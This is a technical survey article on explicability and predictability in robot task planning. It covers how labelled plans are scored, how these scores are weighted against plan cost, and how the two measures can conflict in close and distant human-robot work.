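# How much should a robot's plan favour being understood and being anticipated? Explicability and predictability in close and distant work with people

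## What do explicability and predictability mean, and why weigh them?

Explicability and predictability measure how well a person can make sense of a robot's plan. A plan is explicable to the extent that it matches what an observer would expect the robot to do, given the goal. It is predictable to the extent that an observer who knows the goal and has seen part of the plan can tell what comes next. Both measures come from research on task planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine works out which actions will reach a goal, and in what order. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced the pair in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2017), where they also remarked in passing that the two qualities deserve more weight in some workplaces than in others.

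### The robot's model and the person's

A planner needs a model of the task. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) lay out the standard form in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, such as that the blinds are open and the robot is by the door. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. The model also contains a starting state, a goal (the facts that must hold at the end) and a cost for each action, which the designer may measure in steps, time or energy. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost.

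Suppose a room is too bright and someone asks a robot to darken it. The robot could close the blinds, flip the light switch, or shade the window with its own body. Standing in front of the window may well use the least battery power, since the robot only has to drive there and stop, and that would make it the optimal plan by the robot's own model. Zhang and colleagues use this example to point out that a person would expect the robot to use the blinds or the light switch instead. In Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), an earlier version under the same title, the robot's plan was to break the light bulbs. That could be optimal for a robot that has trouble moving about, but the people in the room may not know that it does.

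In both versions the robot has planned correctly, but the person judges the plan by a different model, called the expected model, which consists of the actions, costs, starting state and goal that he or she believes the robot to have. It can differ from the robot's model in ordinary ways. When Zhang and colleagues had a real robot build towers out of blocks, some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift. Heavy and light blocks looked the same from the outside, though the robot could tell them apart by markers. A plan that avoided the heavy blocks could therefore save the robot effort but look needlessly long to anyone watching.

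The robot has no direct access to the expected model and can only estimate it. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, describe this as a second-order theory of mind, because the robot must estimate what the observer believes about the robot. The expected model can guide the planner but cannot replace the robot's own model because, as Sreedharan and colleagues explain, it may contain plans that the robot cannot carry out or can carry out only with prohibitive effort.

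The planner therefore needs weights. The explicability weight, w_e, is the plan cost a planner will accept to raise the explicability score from 0 to 1, and the predictability weight, w_p, is the equivalent for the predictability score. The robot stands in front of the window when both weights are zero and goes to the blinds when w_e is high enough. The added plan cost depends on the task. In six sets of simulated rover problems, Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary planner with one that also took predictability into account. The second planner's plans were longer by amounts ranging from under 1 percent to about 12 percent.

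### Three measures on a grid

A third related term, legibility, is how quickly a robot's behaviour reveals which of several possible goals it is pursuing. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019) classified such terms because researchers were using them with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. They distinguish the three using a small grid world, in which a robot moves from cell to cell and cannot go backwards.

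The grid that illustrates legibility has three possible goals, and the observer does not know which one is the robot's. A legible plan reveals the goal with its first move, whereas an illegible one starts along a route that would suit all three, so the observer has to wait to find out.

In the explicability example, there is one goal, and the observer knows it. One plan goes straight there. The other takes a detour because the robot has an arm that sticks out and might hit the wall. The detour makes sense under the robot's model, but an observer who doesn't account for the arm sees only an unnecessarily long route.

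Predictability also assumes a known goal, but it matters when several routes to that goal are equally good. Suppose the goal is two cells to the right and one cell up, and the robot can move only right or up. There are three shortest routes: up-right-right, right-up-right and right-right-up. An observer who expects a shortest route will find all three explicable. A completion is a way of finishing the plan that the observer considers possible. If the robot moves up first, only one completion is left. If it moves right first, two are left, and the observer can't tell which is coming until the second move. So up-right-right is the most predictable plan, although it is the same length as the others and no more explicable.

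An explicable plan can therefore be unpredictable. A plan can also be predictable without being explicable, as in the detour around the wall. After the robot's first odd move, only one continuation is likely, so the observer can foresee the rest of a plan they would never have expected at the outset.

The measures also differ in when they apply. A person can judge explicability while the robot works or after it has finished, for example by reading a log of the job. Predictability concerns the part of the plan still to come, so it no longer applies once the plan is over, as Chakraborti and colleagues point out.

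### The same words with other meanings

"Predictable" has another sense in motion planning, which computes the path of an arm or a body rather than a list of actions. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call motion predictable when it matches what an observer would expect, given the goal, and legible when it lets the observer infer the goal quickly and confidently.

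Their example is a robot hand that reaches for one of two objects. Anyone who knows the target would expect a direct reach, but early in that reach the hand could be heading for either object. A reach that bends away from the wrong object makes the target clear sooner, but looks a little strange to someone who already knew the target. They compare this to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly for others, but a friend who opened your diary would expect your everyday scrawl.

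"Predictable" in this sense means that a whole movement matches what the observer expects for a known goal, which is closer to explicability, as defined above, than to predictability. Recent papers still use the word this way. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) treats the most predictable path as the one with the lowest cost. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) scores predictability by the probability the observer would have given the completed movement, knowing the goal.

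Zhang and colleagues related their work to motion planning, writing that "legibility there is analogous to predictability in ours". The analogy is partly right, because in both cases an observer sees the beginning of something and infers what it is leading to. But the observer of legible motion is trying to work out the goal, whereas the observer in Zhang and colleagues' setting already knows the goal and is trying to guess the next task. Their better reason for separating task planning from motion planning is that people will interpret a robot carrying a knife across a room very differently from one carrying a cup along the same path, even though the motions are identical.

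Chakraborti and colleagues call the 2017 usage "somewhat confusing" because explicability and predictability both serve there as routes to the same end, plans closer to what people expect. Their more serious complaint is that the 2017 paper measures explicability by whether people can say what task each action serves, which people can often do even for a plan they did not expect. The robot in front of the window seems to be an example. Once it has parked itself in the light, most people could work out what it is there for, so it might score rather well on the measure, even though the example was supposed to show why the measure is needed.

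One definition covers both senses of "predictable". Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, define the t-predictability of a plan as the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions will correctly infer all the rest. When t is zero, the observer must guess the entire plan from the goal alone, which is Dragan and Srinivasa's sense. When t is one or more, this is the sense that matters on the grid. The connection may be why Chakraborti and colleagues classify Dragan's predictable motion under predictability in their own taxonomy. They note that, before the first move, a predictable plan has to be one of the explicable ones.

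Fisac and colleagues distinguish legibility from predictability with the example of a household robot that picks up a knife while you are cooking together. Legible behaviour lets you infer that the robot is going to slice the vegetables, while predictable behaviour lets you infer the order in which it will slice them.

| Source | Its term | What the observer already has | What the observer infers | Nearest definition above |
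|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa | Predictability | The goal | The whole movement | Explicability |
| Dragan and Srinivasa | Legibility | The start of the movement | The goal | Legibility |
| Zhang and colleagues | Explicability | The goal and the plan so far | The task that each action serves | Explicability |
| Zhang and colleagues | Predictability | The goal and the plan so far | The next task | Predictability |
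| Fisac and colleagues | t-predictability, t of 1 or more | The goal and the first t actions | All remaining actions | Predictability |

### The 2017 remark about weights

Zhang and colleagues give three sentences of advice about weights, all of which were already in the 2015 version. They say a planner should give more preference to explicable and predictable plans where people interact closely with robots, as in an assembly warehouse, because there would be "high risks if the robots act unexpectedly". The relative weights of explicability and predictability may vary between domains, and where robots do not interact closely with people, "predictability may not matter much".

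The remark is plausible but incomplete. It gives no figures and does not define "close". It allows predictability to lose importance at a distance, but does not address whether explicability should too. The reason given, the risk of unexpected action, also does not explain why one should lose importance before the other.

The remark is also about design, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it. Their simulated rover problems involved no people, and the planner considered one measure at a time. In the experiment with the block-building robot, 13 people recruited on campus watched videos of two plans for each of eight problems, one from a planner that minimised cost and one from a planner that also sought explicability. They rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility on average, against 6.92 for the others. This is decent evidence that explicable plans are easier to understand,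 at least on problems that the researchers had picked because the lowest-cost plan was likely to look odd. The experiment doesn't show how to weigh the measures, because it varied neither the weights nor how closely people worked with the robot.

Zhang and colleagues did not test predictability on people, citing limited resources. They expected their conclusions to carry over because explicability and predictability are correlated by definition. This reasoning is in tension with the advice to care less about predictability at a distance. If the two measures always rose and fell together, a designer would gain little from weighting them separately, and the advice would have little effect. It is useful only where the measures diverge, as they do on the grid.

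### Close and distant interaction

A standard distinction in research on human-robot interaction partly defines what counts as close. Goodrich and Schultz, in *Live Document*, the online edition of their survey of the field, divide interaction into proximate and remote. In proximate interaction the person and the robot are in the same place, as when a service robot shares a room with people. In remote interaction they are apart in space or even in time, and the survey's example is the Mars rovers. Remote work with a mobile robot is often called teleoperation or supervisory control.

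This distinction is based on location, which is only a rough guide to how much weight explicability and predictability should get. An unforeseen move causes problems when somebody was relying on a different one. Close interaction is therefore better understood as work in which a person shares space, parts or timing with the robot and must act on what it does next, like a worker who takes parts from the same tray as a robot arm. Distant interaction is work in which a person supervises remotely, checks occasionally or sees only the result, like a manager who checks a warehouse robot's progress once an hour.

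The two distinctions usually agree, but not always. An operator who steers a remote arm through a delicate job has to respond to each of its movements, so on this definition the interaction is close even if the arm is on another continent. Zhang and colleagues' experiment provides the opposite case. The tower-building task was meant to simulate a factory in which robots work beside people, but the robot's goal had nothing to do with theirs, and nobody had to act on its next move. Zhang and colleagues still wanted the robot's plans to be explicable. Their concern was attention rather than danger, because a robot that behaves as expected distracts people less from their own work.

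## How are the two scores computed, and where do the weights enter?

To weigh plan cost against explicability and predictability, a planner needs a number for each. Zhang and colleagues get both numbers from a person who watches a plan unfold and describes what the robot seems to be doing.

### From labels to scores

The designer first lists the tasks that people might see in the robot's behaviour. In the running example of a rover on a small grid, the tasks are COLLECT, STORE and OBSERVE. A person then watches the plan one action at a time and gives each action two labels. The current label is the task the action seems to serve, and the next label is the task the person expects after that one. The person sees the plan only up to the action being labelled, so the next label is a prediction.

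The current label is empty when the person can't see what the action is for, and the next label is empty when they can't tell what comes next or when nothing seems left to do. A label can hold several tasks, but Zhang and colleagues limited each label to one because their labellers found that more convenient.

The rover has to put a resource in a storage area and observe two marked locations. It starts next to a resource, so before it moves the labeller expects COLLECT. The rover drives to the resource and loads it, and both actions look like COLLECT. The storage area is now the nearest target, so the labeller expects STORE. Instead the rover drives to another cell. This is a surprise, but the rover could be heading for a marked location, so the labeller labels the move OBSERVE and still expects STORE. Then the rover drives straight back for no apparent reason, and the labeller leaves both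 labels empty.

To turn labels into scores, write the plan as a₀, a₁, …, a_N, where a₀ is a dummy action that marks the start. Let cur(aᵢ) and next(aᵢ) be the two labels of an action, let ∅ be the empty label, and let a square bracket equal 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The explicability score θ is the share of real actions that have a current label:

θ = (1/N) · Σ [cur(aᵢ) ≠ ∅], for i = 1 to N

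The predictability score β is the share of all actions, including the dummy, at which the person correctly foresaw the next task:

β = (1/(N + 1)) · Σ [cur(aᵢ) holds exactly one task, and either next(aᵢ) = cur(aⱼ) or next(aᵢ), …, next(a_N) are all ∅], for i = 0 to N

Here aⱼ is the first action after aᵢ with a different current label, or the last action if there is none. The alternative after "or" covers the end of the plan, where the correct forecast is that no task remains.

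If the rover's first five labels made up a whole plan, N would be 4 and the counts would be as follows.

| Action | Current label | Next label | Count for θ | Count for β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀, start | START | COLLECT | left out | 1, because COLLECT comes next |
| a₁, drive to the resource | COLLECT | STORE | 1 | 0, because OBSERVE comes next |
| a₂, load it | COLLECT | STORE | 1 | 0, because OBSERVE comes next |
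| a₃, drive to another cell | OBSERVE | STORE | 1 | 0, because the following label is empty |
| a₄, drive back | ∅ | ∅ | 0 | 0, because the current label is empty |

That gives θ = 3/4 and β = 1/5. The labeller could find a reason for most of what the rover did but foresaw little of it.

The drive back lowers β in two ways. It scores nothing itself, and because its empty label differs from OBSERVE, the forecast at a₃ has to match that empty label. The forecast would have counted as wrong even if the rover had stored the resource straight after the drive. Inexplicable actions therefore lower predictability too, which is presumably what Zhang and colleagues mean when they call the two measures correlated by definition.

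β also has a loophole. Because an empty next label can mean "no idea" as well as "nothing left", an observer who gives up forecasting halfway through a plan, but can still name the task behind each action, gets full marks for the second half.

Both scores depend on how finely the designer divides the work into tasks. The label COLLECT does not specify which resource, so an observer who expects the rover to fetch one box when it fetches another has still predicted correctly. That may be good enough for a supervisor, but a worker about to reach for a box needs to know which one the robot will take. In the block-stacking study, the only label was "building tower", so there was nothing for β to measure.

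### Predicting the labels

A planner may consider a great many plans, and nobody can label them all. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a conditional random field (CRF), a statistical model that labels a whole sequence at once instead of treating each item separately. Given the observed features x of a plan and a possible sequence of labels y, it assigns the probability

p(x, y) = (1/Z) · Π Φ(x_A, y_A)

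Each Φ is a factor, a number that is large when a small group of features and labels, A, go well together. Z scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The model used here is a linear-chain CRF, a simple kind in which the factors connect each label only with its neighbours and with the features of its action. For example, one factor might be large when STORE follows COLLECT and the rover is carrying something. Training adjusts the factors to fit plans that people have labelled. For a new plan, the trained model outputs the labels that people would probably give, and the planner computes θ and β from them.

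The features describe an action and the state that results from it. For the rover's first move, they include the action "navigate", the rover's new position, and the positions of the resources and the storage area. In the 2015 version, Zhang and colleagues suggested adding sensor data, such as how crowded the workspace is or where the person is standing, though a planner would have to estimate the person's position in advance. The 2017 model uses only the plan and its states, so its scores are the same whether the observer is next to the robot or in another building. Any difference between close and distant interaction has to enter through the weights.

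The learned scores are approximate. In simulation they were generally between 0.5 and 1.5 times the true values, and a large weight magnifies these errors along with the scores.

Chakraborti and colleagues also worry that when people label a plan, they may be reporting what they would like the robot to do rather than what they expect. Someone who dislikes vacuuming at night may also call it unexpected, and the experiment could not separate preference from expectation. The researchers also question whether a model learned from a crowd fits any one individual, because people can have vastly different expectations about tasks. This second problem seems more serious for close interaction, where the robot has to suit the particular person beside it.

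### From scores to a choice of plan

Zhang and colleagues define the planning problem as finding the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α · dist(π, π*)

where π* is the plan the person expects, dist is the difference between the two plans, and α is a relative weight. Since the robot doesn't know π*, they replace the distance with a function F of the labels. This objective has one weight but there are two scores, and the paper does not give a rule for combining them in F. F can't simply be θ or β, because those go up as a plan gets closer to expectations, whereas a distance goes down.

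There are two ways to use the learned scores. A planner can first generate complete candidates, for instance all plans within a certain cost of the optimum, then score each one and choose. Or it can let the scores steer the search, which Zhang and colleagues consider more efficient. They modify FastForward, a planner that builds a plan forwards from the starting state. At each state it looks at every possible next action, and for each one it sketches the rest of the plan by solving a simplified version of the problem. The CRF labels the plan so far together with the sketch, which yields estimates of θ and β. The planner then computes

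h = f(θ, β, h_cost)

where h_cost is an estimate based on plan cost alone. If the lowest h among the next states beats the best value so far, the planner commits to that state. Otherwise it keeps all of them and searches further.

Any weights on θ and β would have to be inside f, which the paper describes only as "a combination function", without giving a formula or values. The simulations show how much longer the plans became, but not how much extra plan cost the planner would have accepted for a given gain in either score. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues restate the algorithm with a single inexplicability score in place of θ and β, and they also leave f unspecified.

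An explicit objective fills the gap:

J = cost + w_e(1 − θ) + w_p(1 − β)

The planner selects the plan with the lowest J. With w_e = 8, for example, it would accept up to 8 in extra plan cost to raise θ from 0 to 1. Papers that specify how to combine the terms often use a weighted sum. Sreedharan and colleagues assume one to keep the formulation simple, and *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) also uses a weighted sum of an explicability score and plan cost.

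Suppose the rover's five labels describe a finished plan and each of its four real actions costs 1. Then J = 4 + 0.25w_e + 0.8w_p. Suppose an alternative plan takes six actions, all of which a labeller could explain and foresee, so its J is 6 whatever the weights. If w_p is zero, the planner switches to the alternative only when w_e exceeds 8, because the gain in θ is only 0.25. If w_e is zero, it switches once w_p exceeds 2.5. With w_e at 4, the planner keeps the first plan when w_p is 1, since J is 5.8, but switches when w_p is 2, since J rises to 6.6.

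In J, plan cost grows with every action, but θ and β are averages, so one inexplicable action counts for less in a longer plan. It lowers θ by 1/4 in a plan of four actions and by 1/40 in a plan of forty. With w_e = 8, the penalty falls from 2 to 0.2, although the person sees one odd action either way. Zhang and colleagues noted that a planner could also pad a plan with redundant actions to raise its scores, especially if α is large. They think this unlikely to work, because people label actions in context and would not see the point of the padding. That is a fair answer about padding, but odd actions will still count for less in plans that are long for good reasons. A designer who wants each odd action to carry the same penalty could penalise the number of inexplicable actions instead of their share.

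A planner guided by h may also miss the plan with the lowest J. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that turns left into a parking space, parks, then switches on its left indicator. The plan makes sense until that last action, so the explicability of a partial plan can be a poor guide to that of the whole. They describe a search that keeps looking for more explicable plans, within a cost limit, after finding its first solution. The modified FastForward stops at the first plan that reaches the goal, so raising a weight inside f changes the search but doesn't ensure a better score.

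### Other measures of explicability

If the robot has an estimate of the entire expected model, it doesn't need labels. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a plan is explicable when its cost in the expected model is close to that of the best plan there. For the robot that makes a detour because its arm might hit the wall, an observer who ignores the arm might count five moves for the direct route and seven for the detour, a cost difference of two. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) uses the same measure but allows others, such as similarity between plans.

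Using cost difference requires a lot of knowledge about the person, because the robot needs the whole expected model, which *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) assumes as an input. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the measure also assumes people judge plans only by cost. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) instead learns the score from three kinds of distance between plans.

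Cost difference also doesn't account for what else the robot could have done. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) describes an observer who always allows that he or she may not understand the robot at all, perhaps because it has malfunctioned. Explicability is then the probability that the observer still gives to the models he or she does understand. A plan should therefore be more surprising when the robot passed over many better ones, even if the cost difference from the best plan is the same.

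They tested this by showing people two nearly identical maps, one with more routes to the robot's goal. The 22 participants who had expected a straight line rated the robot's route 8.2 out of 10 for surprise on the map with more routes and 7.6 on the other. The difference is small and comes from a small group (p = 0.04), but it is in the predicted direction. If it replicates, the same detour could need a different penalty in an open hall than in a narrow corridor.

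### Other measures of predictability

The simplest alternative to β is to count completions. Sreedharan and colleagues define predictability as inversely proportional to the number of completions that remain in the expected model. On the grid with three shortest routes, moving up first leaves one completion, for a score of 1, and moving right first leaves two, for a score of 1/2. The planner needs to know both the expected model and which completions the person would consider. Someone who thinks only of the shortest routes may see two completions, while someone who thinks of every possible route sees hundreds. Chakraborti and colleagues found surprisingly little work on this question, and most of the planners they surveyed assumed a perfectly rational observer.

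A count treats all completions as equally likely. The t-predictability of Fisac and colleagues instead assumes that the observer expects cheaper completions more than expensive ones. After t actions, the probability that the observer correctly infers the rest of the plan is

P_t = e^(−λ·c(rest)) / Σ e^(−λ·c(r))

where c is the cost of a completion and the sum runs over every possible completion r. The rationality coefficient λ reflects how strongly the observer expects the robot to be efficient. Suppose two completions remain, costing 2 and 3, and the robot intends to take the cheaper one. If λ is 1, P_t is about 0.73. If λ is 3, it is about 0.95. If λ is 0, the observer has no preference and P_t is 1/2, the same as the score from counting.

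The sum can become very long, so Fisac and colleagues tried including only the two lowest-cost completions. For t = 1, this shortcut gave the same plan as the full calculation in 242 of 270 random layouts.

They also tested the formula in an online experiment with 200 participants, in which a robot had five or six targets to visit. Participants watched it visit none, one or two of them and then predicted the order of the rest. The success rates the formula predicted correlated with the actual rates at 0.87, even though the researchers had fixed λ at 1 in advance. This is good evidence for the model where cost is distance travelled, which observers can judge by eye, but weaker evidence for tasks with hidden costs, such as lifting blocks that look alike but differ in weight. Pagliarani and colleagues similarly object to assuming that the observer and the robot share a task cost, since people's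 expectations rarely take the form of an explicit cost.

The planner must also set t, which depends on how much of the plan the person will have seen. Participants generally predicted best when t matched the number of targets they had seen. But planning for t = 2 led to strange opening moves, which frustrated people, and those who had seen two targets did not clearly prefer that robot to the one that planned for t = 1. Fisac and colleagues suspect that a weighted combination of several values of t would work best. The explicability term in J could partly replace that combination by penalising the strange openings.

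In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire that can measure how predictable a robot feels to the people around it, which none of the measures above captures. People rate six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the score is the mean. The questionnaire requires no model of what the person believes, but the person must already have seen the system at work, so a planner can't use it to score a plan it is still considering. A designer could try out a weight and then use the questionnaire to check its effect.

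Even then, the results would need careful interpretation. Schuff and colleagues tested the scale on classifiers, not robots. In one study, 200 people saw whether a program had classified each of 20 restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then predicted how it would classify new sentences. Their ratings on the scale had almost no correlation with their accuracy (r = 0.05), although a statistical model that also accounted for trust, time taken and other factors linked higher ratings to moderately better predictions. Adding random noise to the program made people's predictions worse without lowering their ratings. Explaining its classifications with heatmaps instead of bar charts raised the ratings without improving the predictions. If the same is true of robots, a designer who tuned w_p by questionnaire alone might end up with workers who wrongly feel they can anticipate the robot.

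### Why a weight does not carry over

Suppose one action in a ten-action plan puzzles the labeller, and the plan costs 2 more than the best plan in the expected model. With a weight of 8, the explicability penalty in J is 8 × 0.1 = 0.8. If the designer keeps the weight but replaces 1 − θ with the raw cost difference d, the penalty becomes 16. If the designer instead converts d into a score between 0 and 1, as e^(−λd), the penalty is 6.9 when λ is 1 and about 1.5 when λ is 0.1. To make this plan fully explicable, the planner would therefore add less than one extra step with the original penalty and up to sixteen with the raw cost difference.

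Predictability scores differ in the same way. Suppose an observer has a 0.8 chance of naming the next task correctly at each of five points. β will be about 0.8, but t-predictability is closer to the chance of getting all five right, which is about 0.33 if the guesses are independent. With w_p = 10, the penalty is about 2 for a score of 0.8 and 6.7 for a score of 0.33.

Rescaling w_p can't fix this, because the measures don't all rank plans in the same order. For example, a plan in which the next task is always obvious but the order of later tasks stays open does well on β and badly on t-predictability.

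Mixing measures can also mean scoring a plan against two different observers. In the Bayesian account, Sreedharan and colleagues note that explicability measures allow for a person who is wrong about the robot, while predictability measures have usually assumed that the person's model of it is correct. A planner that combined cost difference with t-predictability could therefore be weighing the reactions of one person who doesn't know about the robot's protruding arm and another who does. The labelling method avoids this because the same people supply both the current and the next labels.

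## When does favouring one cost the other?

The ratio of w_e to w_p would hardly matter if explicability and predictability were as closely correlated as Zhang and colleagues suggest. The way they count labels shows the extent of this correlation.

### Why the scores tend to rise together

An action counts towards β only if it has a current label, and every real action with a current label also counts towards θ. The one exception is the dummy action at the start, which can add 1 to the count for β and nothing to the count for θ. In a plan with N real actions, the labeller makes β(N + 1) correct forecasts and can explain θN actions, so

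β(N + 1) ≤ θN + 1

If a plan has 24 real actions and the labeller forecasts correctly at 20 of the 25 points, β is 0.8. At least 19 of the real actions must then have a label, so θ is at least 0.79. In a long plan, β can exceed θ only slightly.

A planner that aims for a very high β also gets a high θ, but one that aims for a high θ may get a very low β. For example, a labeller might see the purpose of all 24 actions and still expect the wrong task every time, which would make θ 1 and β 0.

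However, this only limits how high β can be, so when β starts well below θ, it can rise while θ falls. A planner could switch from a plan with θ = 0.95 and β = 0.4 to one with θ = 0.85 and β = 0.8 without breaking the rule. The definitions therefore rule out only the most extreme conflicts between the two measures.

### What the simulations found

Zhang and colleagues tested their planner on simulated rover problems in a 4 × 4 grid. Each problem had one to three each of resources, storage areas and locations to observe. The rover also had to visit up to six other cells that were hidden from the observer, so some of its trips looked pointless. A program played the observer. It gave an action a current label only if the action shortened the remaining plan for the known goal, and it usually based the label on the nearest target.

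In each of six trials, the researchers generated 100 problems and compared ordinary FastForward with the version that uses learned scores. When they guided the search by θ alone, explicability rose significantly in every trial, and predictability rose too, but less clearly. Guiding it by β alone raised both scores significantly in every trial. One would expect this asymmetry from the inequality.

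Predictability also seems harder to improve than explicability. In a separate test, the researchers made 20 candidate plans for each known goal and compared the one with the highest predicted score to one picked at random. Plans chosen by explicability score (θ) were significantly more explicable than random ones at almost every level of difficulty, while plans chosen by predictability score (β) were significantly more predictable at only three of the six levels.

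The run guided by β lengthened plans from an average of 23.1 steps to 24.6 over the six trials, or about 6.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase as about 10 percent, which is closer to the worst trials than to the average. They give no plan lengths for the run guided by θ, so there is no way to tell whether raising θ or raising β lengthens plans more.

The simulations probably make the measures look more closely tied than they are, because the researchers kept only problems for which ordinary FastForward produced a plan with a predicted θ below 0.85. These problems leave plenty of room to raise θ, and a low θ also holds β down. The two weights are most likely to compete in problems the researchers excluded, where θ is already close to 1 and a planner can raise β only by choosing among plans that all make sense or by giving up some θ.

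The program that simulated the observer also linked the two scores. When two targets were equally near, it left the action without a label, because Zhang and colleagues treated a tie as "unclear and hence interpreted as inexplicable". A person watching the rover head towards two equally close targets would probably find its movement understandable and be unsure only which target it was going to. That uncertainty belongs under predictability, but the program also counted it against explicability.

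No run gave weight to both scores at once, so the results don't show a designer what happens when the ratio between the weights changes.

### How the measures come apart

Chakraborti and colleagues use the shortest routes and the detour on their grid to argue that a plan can be explicable without being predictable, and vice versa. They also mention explanatory actions, which a robot takes to change what the observer believes about it. For example, the robot with the protruding arm might first hold the arm up to the wall to show that it won't fit. An observer couldn't have foreseen that gesture, but it would make the detour explicable.

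They explain the closer relationship in the 2017 paper by saying that the labelling method "arguably conflates" the two qualities. For example, when the rover drove off unexpectedly after loading the resource, the labeller had forecast a different task but could still name a purpose for the move. The action therefore counted in full towards θ, and the surprise lowered only β. If explicability means matching what the observer would expect, the surprise should have lowered θ too. β therefore partly measures explicability in the ordinary sense, which helps explain why the two seem to go together.

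I think the charge is right about θ, but it is less of a dispute than it sounds, because four of the five people who made it also co-wrote the 2017 paper. In their later book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe the labelling model more mildly, as a proxy for explicability. Fisac and colleagues read the 2017 measure in much the same way. They take it to check whether the plan can be finished in some way that reaches the goal, whereas predictability depends on how likely the observer is to think of the right way to finish it.

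Fisac and colleagues also provide the best evidence from human participants that favouring one quality can reduce the other. In one of their layouts, a robot has to visit five numbered targets. The shortest route starts at target 5, after which target 4 is the obvious next stop, but the order of the last three remains unclear. If the robot starts at target 1 instead, the route is longer and the first move may surprise people, but they can then easily guess that it will continue 2-3-4-5.

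The same conflict appears in their online experiment. Participants who had seen no targets knew only the goal, so they were close to judging explicability, and they guessed best when the robot took the shortest route. Participants who had seen one target guessed better when the robot had planned for them than when it took the shortest route.

The experiment was not meant to show how often this happens. From 270 random layouts, the researchers kept the 176 in which their three planners chose three different orders, and from those they picked layouts where planning for predictability promised the largest gains. In the other 94 of the 270, just over a third, at least two planners chose the same order. So even in a task that tends to produce the conflict, changing the objective often makes no difference to the plan.

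### Odd openings

The conflict is clearest when a plan starts strangely but leaves few ways to continue. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) describes an office robot that can move only down, left or right and can't revisit a cell. Its manager thinks it is fetching either coffee or mail. One five-step opening makes little sense for either errand but leaves the robot only one path, so the manager can foresee every move after that.

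Whether a planner would choose such an opening depends on when predictability starts to count. Sreedharan and colleagues give each time step i its own weight, αᵢ, and add up the penalties:

Σ αᵢ · (1 − P(rest of the plan | first i steps))

If only the fifth step has any weight, the first five moves can be arbitrarily odd without lowering predictability. If earlier steps also have weight, odd opening moves lower predictability as well as explicability, because the manager would not have guessed them. A high w_p can therefore do less harm to a person who has to coordinate with the robot from its first move than to one who joins in later, at least if the designer sets these weights to match when each person starts coordinating.

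An odd opening can also fail to make the rest of the plan predictable. If it makes the observer doubt that they understand the robot at all, any continuation might seem possible. Suppose there are ten ways to continue, and an observer who understands the robot would give the right one a probability of 0.9, while one who doesn't would give each a probability of 0.1. If the opening leaves the observer only half convinced that they understand the robot, the probability of the right continuation falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Sreedharan and colleagues expect this kind of doubt to affect predictability relatively little, but their formula uses the probability that the observer gave to each model of the robot before it moved. If it used the probability after the opening, the effect could be large. The office robot avoids this problem only because it has a single path left.

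There is some evidence that people do lose confidence in this way. Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) told participants that a robot might be fetching coffee or mail, or doing something else. One group saw it start in a roundabout way that ruled out the mail, which should have suggested coffee. Of the 30 people whose answers counted, 27 said it was fetching neither. When another group saw a more sensible start, 28 of 31 correctly said coffee. The participants were guessing the robot's goal, not its next moves, so this is only indirect evidence about predictability.

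Scoring predictability at every step makes strange opening moves less attractive but doesn't remove the conflict with explicability. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) describes an observer who bets on the robot's next action at each step, choosing at random when several seem equally likely. The predictability penalty is the probability that the bet fails. Explicability has a separate penalty, the probability the observer assigns to the robot behaving randomly.

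Whether explicability and predictability conflict can depend on the layout of the room. Suppose a robot can cross an open floor by a direct route with three points where two moves look equally good. An observer betting on each move would lose half a bet at each of these points on average, or 1.5 in all. If the robot instead set off the wrong way and entered a corridor with no turnings, the observer would almost certainly lose the first bet and win the rest, for a total loss of about 1. The corridor is more predictable, although setting off towards it looks odd. If the direct route had only one such point, the observer would lose 0.5 on average, and the direct route would be better on both measures.

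### A choice between three plans

An invented example shows how the weights settle such conflicts. Suppose a planner has found three plans and measures plan cost in minutes.

| Plan | Plan cost | θ | β | J when w_e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 14 + 0.7w_p |
| B | 12 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 12.5 + 0.6w_p |
| C | 13 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 14.5 + 0.2w_p |

With both weights at zero, the planner chooses A, which has the lowest cost. With w_e at 10, A is always worse than B, so the choice is between B, which makes more sense to the observer, and C, which is easier to foresee. The planner chooses B when w_p is below 5 and C when w_p is above 5.

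The exact threshold depends on scores that the planner can only estimate. If plan C's true β were 0.6, the planner should not switch until w_p reached 10. The learned scores in the 2017 simulations often had larger errors than in this example.

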